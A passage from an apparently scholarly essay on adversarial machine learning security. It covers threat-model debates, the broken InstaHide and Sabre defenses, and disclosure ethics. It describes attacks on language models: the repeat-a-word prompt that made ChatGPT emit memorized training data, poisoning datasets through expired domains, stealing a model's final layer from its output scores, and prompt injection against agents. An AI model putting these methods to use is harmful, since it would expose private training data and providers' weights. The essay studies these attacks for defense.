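Unlike his co-authors, Goodfellow thought the number of these errors usually mattered less for security than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered version of each image. These versions are an extremely small fraction of all possible images, but an attacker can find them directly.

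The group also ran a small experiment on the adversarially trained network that Madry's team had built for handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken this network while staying within its limit on pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and altered only the background, which left the digit clearly legible but lowered the network's accuracy to 0%. They then drew random lines across images, without using the network's weights or training data, and half the time found an error within six queries. These results did not surprise them, because Madry's team had never claimed protection against such changes. But someone posting a forbidden picture to a social network could make this kind of change.

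They concluded that researchers should either start from a realistic attacker or present their defenses as "machine learning contributions and not security contributions". They thought errors from small changes were worth fixing either way. As a model for security work, they pointed to an older project in which researchers noticed spammers misspelling telltale words and built a filter to handle the misspellings. The filter could still fail in the worst case, but it addressed something spammers were actually doing.

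### The two keynotes of May 2018

Two months earlier, Goodfellow and Evans had given the keynotes at the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop. Goodfellow, the machine learning researcher, called the problem of small image perturbations a "toy game" and said on a slide that it was "not a current, applied security problem", though he might have been expected to defend it as one.

He defended it as a way of getting labels cheaply. To test a classifier on images outside a dataset, researchers need correct labels for them, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the old label still applies. On this view, researchers should make the limit as large as they can without changing what the image shows, even if the change is visible.

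This also explains why he preferred a limit on each pixel to one on the overall distance between images. In a comparison of handwritten digits, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in overall distance. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to another 4 moved it 4.8 from the original, though it was still obviously a 4. An overall limit loose enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow an attacker to turn some 4s into 9s. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel this cannot happen, because even the closest pair of different digits differed by 0.76 in at least one pixel. (He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.)

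Evans, the security researcher, began with malware, where pixel distance has no meaning. For a malicious file x, he defined an adversarial example as any file x′ that meets two conditions:

classifier(x′) = "benign" and behavior(x′) = behavior(x)

The two files need not resemble each other in any other way. His group tested this definition on 500 malicious PDF files. Their program deleted, inserted and replaced parts of each file at random, opened the results in a virtual machine to check that they were still harmful, and kept the ones the detector rated least suspicious. Some files needed a complicated series of changes to evade the detector, but inserting one particular element was enough for 162 of the 500.

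Evans had three objections to defining adversarial examples by distance. Any classifier with boundaries between its classes has inputs close to those boundaries, so every model has adversarial examples under this definition. The distance limit on the attacker is unnatural. The definition also treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable, though some take far more work to find than others.

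So the two speakers mostly agreed about the facts. Goodfellow wanted to keep the small-change problem for basic research, and compared it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. Evans was more worried that defining an attack as a small change would lead researchers to build bad defenses that erase small changes, as his own group had done with a detector called feature squeezing. But he did not dismiss the work entirely. Another researcher had compared machine learning to alchemy, and Evans noted that alchemy was wrong but led to modern chemistry.

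### What happens to deployed systems

These arguments relied largely on imagined attackers. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had the advantage of full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. The team came from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington and included specialists in both machine learning and systems security. Ivan Evtimov had also helped design the stop sign attack.

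They found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model might let through an invalid input that the next was not designed to handle. Improving the accuracy of each model does not fix this. They concluded that no known defense, including those nobody had broken, gave guarantees against the attacks that deployed systems were most likely to face.

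They proposed instead using work factor, an old idea from systems security that means the effort an attack requires. Even when they knew everything about the software and the models, their own attacks seldom worked the first time, so a system could stop answering someone who sends several bad inputs in a row. They also noticed that objects designed to fool a camera often worked in some frames of a video and not in others, so a sudden change of answer between frames might indicate an attack.

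Evtimov and colleagues did not think machine learning researchers could simply copy established security practice. Programmers routinely reject invalid inputs and patch faulty code, but both are difficult with a model whose behavior nobody fully understands.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contains the best evidence about actual attackers. The group, which included employees of Meta and the security company Norton, described how Facebook deals with spam. Before a model analyzes the content of a post, other layers check whether a program is posting it and whether the account is genuine and behaving normally. A spammer must get past every layer and usually cannot tell which one caught them. Most academic attacks, by contrast, assume a single model that the attacker can query without limit.

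They then looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector had analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers had to go through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). On some pages, they had left out the logo or the name.

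Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not be certain how attackers had made these pages. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure. An attacker who uses gradients will often aim for a confident wrong answer, and the detector would not have sent an analyst a page it had confidently misclassified. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and work some of the time, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced.

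Apruzzese and colleagues examined a phishing contest in which four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant needed 608, so the winners' attack was more efficient by the usual academic measure. But it had taken two people 42 days, while the third-placed entrant had worked alone and finished in 12. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore wanted threat models to include the attacker's time and expertise, along with the cost of the defense. Security researchers, as well as machine learning researchers, were neglecting these practical matters. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 27% did not mention costs, and only 20% reported experiments on real systems.

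Companies might be right to leave their models undefended if simpler attacks are more common, but many may never have considered the question. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who built or supplied data for machine learning models at companies. They recruited participants through Upwork, a freelancing website, without mentioning security in the advertisement. The interviews averaged 80 minutes and followed a guide, though interviewers could ask further questions.

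Nearly half of the participants had not heard of attacks on machine learning models, and only one had implemented a defense. None monitored their models for such attacks. Several had no contact with their company's security staff, and one said that the two teams lived in "two different sets of worlds". Often nobody was responsible for protecting the model, and some participants assumed that the security team was. One thought that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, though his company let outsiders query its models.

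Mink and colleagues did not claim that these 21 people were representative. Freelancers on Upwork tend to be young and male, and may have less contact with security staff than permanent employees at a large technology company. Still, the interviews suggest that Evtimov's approach could be hard to put into practice. If many weaknesses lie between components, someone has to understand the whole system, and these participants often did not know what the neighboring team was doing.

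### Whether a defense has to be nearly perfect

Kevin Eykholt, another designer of the stop sign attack, later argued with colleagues that reviewers accept attacks like his even when they rest on generous assumptions, but expect a defense to withstand every attack anyone might invent. They counted 21 papers on attacks of this kind at two major security conferences in 2023, and only 4 on defenses.

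One of their examples was an attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker was assumed to be a doctor or nurse who had full access to the detection model and knew a good part of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues calculated that 30% of one week's log was about 24,700 entries, while a doctor seeing 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The estimate of 140 is probably too low because it leaves out what the doctor might learn from colleagues, but the gap is very large. They also pointed out that anyone with this much access to the hospital's computers could probably bypass the model.

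They objected in particular to the advice from the 2018 re-tests that a defender should not assume a limit on the number of attack steps. They asked why a model should answer thousands of nearly identical queries when websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. To test this, they added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. The detector reduced the successes of a black-box attack on an adversarially trained classifier from 100 to 13 in 100 trials.

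The attacker could get around this by sending ordinary images between the attack queries. With 35 rounds of ordinary images, the attack succeeded in 23 trials, and with longer gaps attacks nearly always worked. By the standard of the 2018 re-tests, an adaptive attack had broken the defense. Eykholt and colleagues preferred to say that the detector had made the attack slower and harder, and that it would catch an attacker who guessed the gap wrongly. Both descriptions are accurate, because a defense that can be beaten may still slow an attacker down.

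A more serious weakness of monitoring is that an attacker who has a copy of the model, or can train a good substitute, can prepare the attack in private and send only the finished input. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could train a substitute using ordinary queries. Security researchers had already used a similar method against Proofpoint, an email filtering company that had included its model's scores in the headers of scanned messages. The researchers used these scores to train their own copy of the model and design messages that would get past the original.

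The complaint about reviewers is harder to judge. Eykholt and colleagues described two defense papers that a conference had rejected in 2020. In one case, a reviewer suspected that the defense only made gradients hard to use, but did not offer an attack. This must have frustrated the authors, but so many published defenses had failed for this reason that the suspicion was reasonable. Eykholt and colleagues did not claim that either defense worked.

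### Why the simplest case still matters

The main reply to all of these critics is that small changes are the easiest case for the defender. Suppose A is the set of small changes and B is the set of all changes that keep an image's content. Every change in A is also in B, so for any image:

the maximum of loss over B ≥ the maximum of loss over A

An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can do at least as much damage as one who is. Small changes reduced the accuracy of Madry's network on CIFAR-10 to 47%, so a less restricted attacker could reduce it to 47% or lower. Failure against small changes therefore shows that a network is also vulnerable to less restricted attackers, but resisting small changes is much weaker evidence that it can resist those attackers, as the experiment with background pixels showed.

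Gilmer and colleagues accepted that Goodfellow and others had chosen small changes as a toy problem in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones, but objected that this had not happened. The best methods trained models directly against the kind of change used in the test and gave little protection against other kinds. Goodfellow still thought the research could teach people something about deep networks that would later help with security.

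The reply also assumes that the attacker can make the small changes. Someone standing in front of a camera cannot set every pixel, as someone uploading a file can. Evtimov and colleagues thought that most of the attackers who mattered in practice had to go through a camera. For the systems those attackers target, even failing the standard test is weak evidence of immediate danger.

Someone who plants an instruction on a web page for an agent to read can write anything, and the text does not have to stay close to an original, so the objection to small-change rules is at least as strong for agents as for image classifiers. Apruzzese's point that attackers choose easy methods also applies to agents, but it no longer suggests that the model's own weaknesses can wait. This is because the easiest attack on an agent may be a sentence addressed to the model, whereas the easiest attack on a self-driving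 car was to knock over the sign, which did not involve the model.

Protecting the whole system also still makes sense, because an agent can do less damage if the software around it restricts its actions. Monitoring queries seems less promising, because an attacker can often practise on another copy of the agent. Eykholt and colleagues called prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) the "new face of adversarial evasion". They compared safety training to adversarial training because developers add known attacks to the training data in both. They also worried that research on language models would repeat the previous decade's work on images.

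## InstaHide and Sabre: disputes with the authors of broken defenses

After the 2018 re-tests, the attackers and most of the defense teams agreed on what the results showed. Two later disputes were more bitter. The first, in 2020, was over InstaHide, a privacy scheme whose inventors thought it might be worth using even if someone could break it. The second, in 2024, was over Sabre, a defense whose inventors changed it each time an attack succeeded. Nicholas Carlini worked on the attacks in both cases.

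### How InstaHide encodes a picture

Hospitals might train better models if they pooled their patients' scans, but sharing the scans may break privacy law. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own data and sends only gradients to a central server, but an eavesdropper can sometimes rebuild the training images from the gradients. Cryptography can prevent this but slows training by orders of magnitude. Differential privacy adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the trained model. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) cites results in which accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.0% with differential privacy and 94.8% without it.

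The four inventors of InstaHide, who worked at Princeton, wanted something cheaper. Their scheme encodes a private image in four steps:

1. Rescale the pixels so that each value lies between −1 and 1.
2. Choose a second private image at random, plus at least two from a large public collection such as ImageNet. The total number of images is k.
3. Give the images random weights that add up to 1, and add them together pixel by pixel. Mix the labels of the two private images using the same weights.
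4. Toss a coin for each pixel and flip its sign if the coin comes up heads.

For example, suppose k is 4 and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At one position, the two private images have values of 0.8 and −0.4, and the public ones have 0.2 and −0.6. The mixture is 0.32 − 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.18, so the encoded pixel is either 0.18 or −0.18.

The model trains directly on the encoded images. Each private image gets a fresh encoding on every pass through the data, and the random choices are never reused. With k at 4, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 90% and 91%, and training took less than 5% longer than usual.

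Huang and colleagues already knew that mixing alone was unsafe, because two mixtures that share a private image resemble each other. They hoped the sign flips would hide the resemblance. An attacker would then have to guess which public images went into each mixture. With about 10 million candidates and k = 4, there would be 10¹⁴ combinations. They gave reasons to think no attack would be much faster. One was a proof that the search is hard for arbitrary lists of numbers, but they acknowledged that photographs are not arbitrary.

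They also invited attacks through a public contest, the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), which offered 5,000 encodings of 100 secret images, with k increased to 6. According to the InstaHide paper, an attack would succeed if it "substantially recovers a significant fraction of original images".

### The reconstruction attack

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. They began by replacing every encoded pixel with its absolute value. This loses no information, because the signs were random, and it removes the effect of the fourth step. The revised InstaHide paper acknowledges in a footnote that flipping signs at random is equivalent to keeping only the absolute values.

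The attackers then worked out which of the 5,000 encodings shared a private image. Each private image appeared in about 100 encodings. The attackers trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings shared an image, and it was right 91% of the time. They used it to form rough groups, then trained a second network to compare an encoding with four members of a group, which raised the accuracy to 96%. A matching algorithm then assigned every encoding to exactly two groups, one for each private image in it.

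Finally, they solved for the images. They could read the weights λ₁ and λ₂ from the published labels in most cases, so for each encoded pixel they had

|encoded pixel| = |λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + p|

where x₁ and x₂ are the unknown private pixels and p is the contribution of the public images. Because the public images differ each time, p behaves like random noise. The attackers searched for the private pixels that made the sum of all the p² values as small as possible. Huang and colleagues had expected a larger k to make the scheme safer, but it helped this attack, since a mixture of many public images looks more like random noise than a mixture of a few.

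Training the first network took about 10 hours, and solving the challenge took less than another hour. Carlini put the cost of renting the hardware at under $20.

The team also found a separate attack on the challenge. The inventors had used an ordinary random number generator for the sign flips, and the attackers worked out its internal state and reversed the flips, which took 120 hours of processor time. This attack would have been impossible if the inventors had published absolute values, because there would have been no signs to recover. The challenge's leaderboard scores attacks by how similar the recovered images are to the originals, with 1 meaning identical. This attack scored 0.98, and two versions of the general attack scored 0.90 and 0.79. The 0.98 depended on a bug that is easy to fix, as stated on the leaderboard.

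### Whether anyone can break an undefined promise

*InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) mainly criticizes InstaHide's inventors for making no claim that anyone could refute. They called the scheme private without defining privacy, so Carlini's team had to supply definitions and test the scheme against them.

The stricter definition requires that an attacker who sees an encoding cannot tell which of two images it came from. The team proved that no encoding can meet this standard if models can learn many unrelated things from it. Suppose an attacker trains models to answer 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions about an image using its encoding, and each model is right 60% of the time. About 600 answers will match the true image, but only about 500, and rarely more than 550, will match an unrelated one, so the attacker can tell which image was encoded.

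This theorem does not refute what the inventors hoped for. In their slides *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020, later updated), they acknowledged that an encoded picture of a dog still reveals that it shows a dog. They hoped the encoding hid most of the rest. The reconstruction attack is stronger evidence against this hope, because it is hard to think of a useful definition of privacy that allows an attacker to recover the picture.

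Carlini's complaint was also somewhat overstated, at least as it applies to the revised paper. There the inventors considered an attacker who has many encodings of each image, and conjectured that it is hard to tell which encodings came from the same image and to recover the image. The attack succeeded at both tasks. The conjecture was still vague, because the inventors did not specify how much work "hard" meant.

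Sanjeev Arora, the senior inventor, replied on his blog that his team had not meant InstaHide to be as strong as RSA, an encryption method that protects much internet traffic. Carlini called this moving the goalposts and said the paper had never mentioned such a limit. The revised version mentions it. Another inventor, Zhao Song, defended the general idea in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020): "A secure system is not something that you can break or not break". He thought the better questions were how quickly someone could break it and what would happen then.

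Song's position is reasonable, and close to the idea of work factor, which some security researchers recommend for deployed systems. But it requires a good estimate of how much work an attack takes. By the inventors' formula, the obvious attack on the challenge would have needed to search 10²⁸ combinations, but the actual attack took less than a day.

In the slides, the inventors accepted that their original security argument might fail when an attacker has many encodings of the same image. They proposed a new conjecture, specific enough for others to refute, that the work needed to recover a set of images grows at least as fast as the cube of their number. However, cryptographers generally consider an attack efficient if the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, so by their standard InstaHide would be broken even if the conjecture were true. The inventors estimated that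 attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take over 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. At Carlini's rental price, 2,000 hours would cost about $3,300. That may be enough to protect holiday photos, but probably not a hospital's scans.

The inventors had two better arguments. One was that the attack needed many encodings of each image. Carlini and colleagues did attack single encodings, and identified all three public images in the mixture 69% of the time, but they assumed the attacker had the whole public collection, which contained only 9,900 images in their test. The other argument was that the inventors had recommended a far larger collection, with random patches cut from each image.

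The other argument was that in federated learning an eavesdropper sees gradients and would first have to recover the encodings from them. The attack didn't test this, so it didn't show that the gradients were unsafe. But the inventors had argued that InstaHide was safe to use in federated learning because the gradients reveal no more than the encodings do, and this gave no assurance once the encodings turned out to reveal the pictures.

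Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, later stopped the original attack simply by altering the training images at random, as many developers already do to improve accuracy. They then showed that this version of InstaHide was insecure too.

### The Bell Labs Prize

InstaHide came second among 208 proposals for the 2020 Bell Labs Prize and won $50,000 (Nokia, 2020). Carlini published his criticism two days after the winners were announced on 3 December and called the award a "grave error". He said he had not objected when kBouncer, a defense he broke in 2013, won a $200,000 Microsoft prize, because that award came before his attack.

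He also criticised the inventors for not withdrawing their entry. On 7 December he added a correction saying the inventors had told him that they had disclosed the attack to the prize committee, which made the award with full knowledge of it. This largely answers his criticism of the inventors, but it doesn't explain why the judges chose InstaHide. They may have valued the idea more than its present security. Arora himself called InstaHide "probably a first-cut solution".

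Carlini had also complained that the inventors were slow to post his team's solutions on the leaderboard. The team sent its random-number result on 8 November, but it did not appear until 6 December. The general solution appeared three days after the team sent it. But he praised the experiments and the code, and said that the paper's first author, Yangsibo Huang, a doctoral student early in her studies, had done her part flawlessly.

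### Sabre's impossible results

Sabre, by Diallo and Patras, tries to remove an attacker's noise from an input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Unlike InstaHide, the paper made precise claims. It reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defense. These attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, the usual limit. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024.

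Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out two results that no correct test could have produced. The first was an accuracy of over 60% on handwritten digits when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so for every pixel x

|x − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

This means the attacker is allowed to turn every image into the same solid grey square, which contains no information about the original digit. A classifier that always outputs "7" will be right only on the 7s. With ten equally common digits, no classifier can average more than 10% accuracy, whatever defense it uses.

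The second result was that Sabre was more accurate under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%) on a set of speech recordings. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy. The attack used in the test was therefore less effective than no attack. The detailed figures also contained one of the warning signs from the 2018 re-tests. Accuracy was higher under a 20-step attack (95.68%) than under a one-step attack (91.21%), although the 20-step attack should have been stronger.

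Carlini thought these errors were so well known that he did not need to explain them himself. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), he gave the language model GPT-4 a checklist for evaluating defenses, along with images from the Sabre paper. Its answers identified both problems, and he checked that they were correct.

### The Sabre authors' reply

Carlini sent Diallo and Patras his criticisms of the evaluation in advance and printed their reply in full. They objected that generative models make factual errors and should not judge research papers. On the speech results, they explained that Sabre filters more strongly when it finds more noise. They argued that ordinary recordings are noisy too, so removing the noise can improve accuracy on both attacked and unattacked inputs. Carlini answered that leaving the recordings unchanged would then have been a stronger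 attack than the ones in the paper.

They accepted that the argument about grey images was "theoretically sound" but said "this does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". A claim of robustness covers every change within the limit, including those the tests failed to find. A standard attack algorithm might miss the grey square, but a person can find it without one.

They also disagreed about the meaning of "adaptive attack". The Sabre paper said the defense was almost as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. Diallo and Patras explained that they meant attacks that choose the best of several existing methods for each input, and they considered designing an attack against Sabre itself "outside the scope of the paper". According to Carlini, they told him privately that Sabre was meant to withstand only the attacks in the paper. That would have been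 a legitimate, if modest, aim, but the paper did not state it, and most security researchers would have understood the claim about adaptive attacks in the usual, stronger sense.

Diallo and Patras gave a better, though incomplete, answer about the comparison with adversarial training. For digits at a limit of 0.3, the Sabre paper reported an accuracy of about 30% for adversarial training, while other researchers had reported around 90%. Diallo and Patras said they had trained against a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. This may explain the low figure, but it also means they compared Sabre with a weak version of its main competitor.

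### Four versions and four breaks

The published reply dealt with the evaluation. On the attacks themselves, Diallo and Patras responded mainly by releasing new code.

| Version of Sabre | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | Accuracy under attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | an unnecessary stand-in for the filter's gradient | removed the stand-in | 0% on digits and CIFAR-10 |
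| First repair | rounding with a slope of the wrong sign | added a stand-in | 79% on digits, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Second repair, May 2024 | rounding with a slope of zero | skipped the rounding during the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third repair, June 2024 | unknown | reversed the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The original code's stand-in was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a 2018 technique for attacking defenses that have no useful gradient. Sabre's filter had a useful gradient, but the test code treated the filter as if it did nothing and so discarded information the attack needed. Diallo and Patras said they had used BPDA only to make sure the code was differentiable. According to Carlini, they acknowledged that removing it reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0%.

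Their first repair rounded each pixel before filtering it. Ordinary rounding has no useful slope, so they wrote a version that was supposed to be smooth. In effect, it returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the original pixel. This made its slope slightly negative almost everywhere, so gradient attacks moved away from the inputs they were meant to find.

Rounding explains the repaired defense's 79% on digits. Digit images are mostly pure black and white, and this version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 usually disappeared. In 2017, researchers measured a 13% attack success rate against this kind of rounding alone. The rate against Sabre with rounding was 21%, so the rest of Sabre did not seem to be helping, though the two figures come from different attacks. When Carlini let the pixels keep one decimal place, his attack succeeded every time.

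He had trained the CIFAR-10 model for this test himself, because Diallo and Patras had not supplied one. They told him that the repair needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and then asked the conference's program chairs for help. He published what he had on 6 May, when the conference was two weeks away. The code and an official model arrived later that month, and he broke this version the same day.

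The third repair removed all the rounding. Carlini first ran the standard attack unchanged, and the accuracy rose to 100%. He then reversed the direction of the attack's steps, which lowered the accuracy to 4%. He did not establish why this worked. He offered Diallo and Patras the altered images so they could check the result, but says they were unwilling.

### Whether a repaired defense is the same defense

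Diallo and Patras said the rounding had always been part of Sabre, and that they left it out of the paper because it was an unimportant detail. Carlini replied that if the rounding was unimportant, the defense in the paper did not work, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. This argument is hard to answer, and the June release weakened Diallo and Patras's position. They said the release matched the original experiments, but it contained no rounding, even though they had earlier said that rounding was necessary and had been accidentally left out of the first release.

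Authors sometimes have good reason to say that an attacker tested the wrong thing, as the inventors of stochastic activation pruning did. That dispute was easier to resolve than the one over Sabre because both teams agreed on what the defense was, while Sabre's definition kept changing.

Inventors should be free to repair a defense after an attack, as cryptographers do. But the old measurements do not apply to the new version, which needs its own description and tests. The attack still shows that the published claim about the old version was wrong.

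### How the paper got through review

The Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted Sabre even though a 2018 paper had already described the relevant warning signs. That paper had won an award at a conference in machine learning, a field whose papers security researchers often criticize for testing defenses too weakly.

The same symposium had accepted a similar case, AI-Guardian, in 2023. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The paper also claimed that an attacker able to overwrite the central 90% of a picture could not fool the classifier, though most handwritten digits lie entirely within that area.

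Carlini thought the reviewers either lacked the knowledge to notice these errors or were too busy to check for them. He acknowledged that they were volunteers and that several people he respected had advised him not to write about it. He also suspected that impressive claims tempt reviewers more than small improvements do. That same year, Eykholt and his colleagues made the opposite complaint, that security reviewers were too hard on defenses. Both complaints could be true if few reviewers know how to test a defense and so have trouble telling a sound paper from a faulty one.

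Carlini ended his post by offering to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense before he did. He limited the offer to four leading security conferences, because machine learning conferences accepted too many of these papers.

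## When to publish an attack: ChatGPT's training data, model stealing and Glaze

InstaHide and Sabre were research proposals with few if any users, so publishing attacks on them put hardly anyone at risk. Publishing a flaw in a product with millions of users is riskier because it may help people exploit the flaw. Coordinated disclosure reduces this risk only if the product's owner can fix the flaw.

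*Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) argues that the easier a flaw is to patch, the longer its finder should wait before publishing, and that if nobody can patch it, the finder should publish at once. A flaw in a website is easy to patch because its developers can correct the code in one place, and every visitor is safe from then on. As an example of a flaw nobody could patch, Carlini imagined someone breaking AES, a cipher that protects huge amounts of stored data. A new cipher would not help people whose encrypted files an attacker had already copied, and while the finder waited, more people would rely on the broken one.

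The decision to publish also depends on whether the people at risk can act on a warning. As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found that he could change any other student's enrollment if that student visited a web page he controlled. The flaw was simple to patch in principle, but the people who had built the system had left. He kept quiet for four years, partly because students had to use the system and could not have protected themselves if he had warned them.

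When he began attacking machine learning models, he usually told only the researchers whose work he was attacking, because hardly anyone was using the models. He became more careful as companies put the models into products.

### Training data from ChatGPT

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, so it sometimes reproduces that text exactly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text, verbatim, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that had appeared in only one training document.

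ChatGPT at first seemed much safer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) thousands of random fragments of web text to continue. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

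The team then asked the chat model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some of it came word for word from the training data. The attack worked only with single-token words, and "company" produced 164 times as much training text as "know". Nasr and colleagues did not know exactly why the attack worked, but they suspected that a long repetition acts like the marker that separates documents in training, after which a model ignores what came before and starts afresh.

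OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team needed another way to tell copied text from invented text. They collected nine terabytes of public web text and counted an output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row matched it. To choose this threshold, they looked at news articles written after they had collected the web text, and found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens.

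With $200 worth of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that about 17% contained real details the model had memorized, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

It is less certain how much an attacker with more money could recover. Over 93% of the passages turned up only once, which suggests that there were many more to find. A standard statistical estimate gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. The team considered this far too low and thought the total was more likely to be hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. But they reached this larger figure by assuming that ChatGPT would behave like GPT-Neo, an open model they had queried much more heavily.

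The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August, and gave the company 90 days before publishing. In early August, other people independently discovered the repetition trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they did not realise that the output was training data. The exploit was therefore partly public before OpenAI received the report, though not its most harmful use.

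The case fits Carlini's rule because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could block the exploit. However, blocking it did not remove the memorized text from the model. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest recovered passages and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of them correctly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. Chat training had made the text harder to extract, but a different prompt might still have extracted it.

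This is why Carlini usually publishes attacks of this kind immediately. If someone has released a model trained on private records, a delay doesn't help the people in those records, but an early warning may stop someone else from releasing a similar model. He applies the same reasoning to schemes for encoding private data, like InstaHide. A new scheme has no users at first, and anyone who publishes data encoded with it can't take the data back.

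### Poisoning a dataset through expired domains

Many collections of training images are lists of web addresses, and people training a model download the pictures themselves. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can buy the name and put different pictures at the same addresses. Anyone who downloads the collection afterwards will train on the new pictures. Carlini reports that he and his colleagues could carry out a practical attack this way for less than $100.

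The researchers told the owners of the affected datasets, who added integrity checks before the paper came out. Such a check typically stores a fingerprint computed from each original picture file, so that a downloader can reject any picture that no longer matches. It protects only people who run it, and a strict check will also reject a picture that the website's rightful owner has merely resized.

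Carlini's team wanted to publish even though the owners had fixed the problem, because other people were likely to build datasets with the same weakness. He had done the same with his first research paper, on browser extensions. He and his coauthors let the developers fix the bugs it described, then published it so that other developers could avoid that type of bug.

### Stealing the last layer of a language model

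Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their main models secret, and usually the size of the models too. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that anyone paying for ordinary access could work out one layer of weights. (Copying a whole model is a different problem, and they saw no obvious way to extend their method to it.)

In its last step, a language model has condensed the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights W to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

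scores = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. The open model LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the version. The 32,000 scores can't vary independently, since they are all computed from those few thousand numbers.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b. It scores "cat" as a, "dog" as b, "sun" as a + b, and "sea" as 2a − b. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores:

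| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector (secret) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Score for "cat" | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Score for "dog" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score for "sun" | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Score for "sea" | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Each score for the third prompt is twice the score for the second minus the score for the first. For "sea", this is 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. The scores for any further prompt will also be some mixture of the first two columns, so the attacker concludes that the hidden vector has two numbers.

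Mathematicians call the number of independent columns in a matrix its rank. If Q is the matrix of scores from n prompts and H is the matrix of their hidden vectors, then

Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank equals h once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts, unless W or H has an unusually low rank. Real scores contain small rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attackers therefore calculated how much the scores vary in each independent direction (the singular values of Q) and looked for the point where the variation suddenly drops to almost nothing.

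They tried this on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of the published 768, and then found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

An attacker can also use the scores to recover W itself, but only multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. For example, doubling every weight in W and halving every number in the hidden vectors would leave the scores the same, so no attacker could detect the change from the scores alone.

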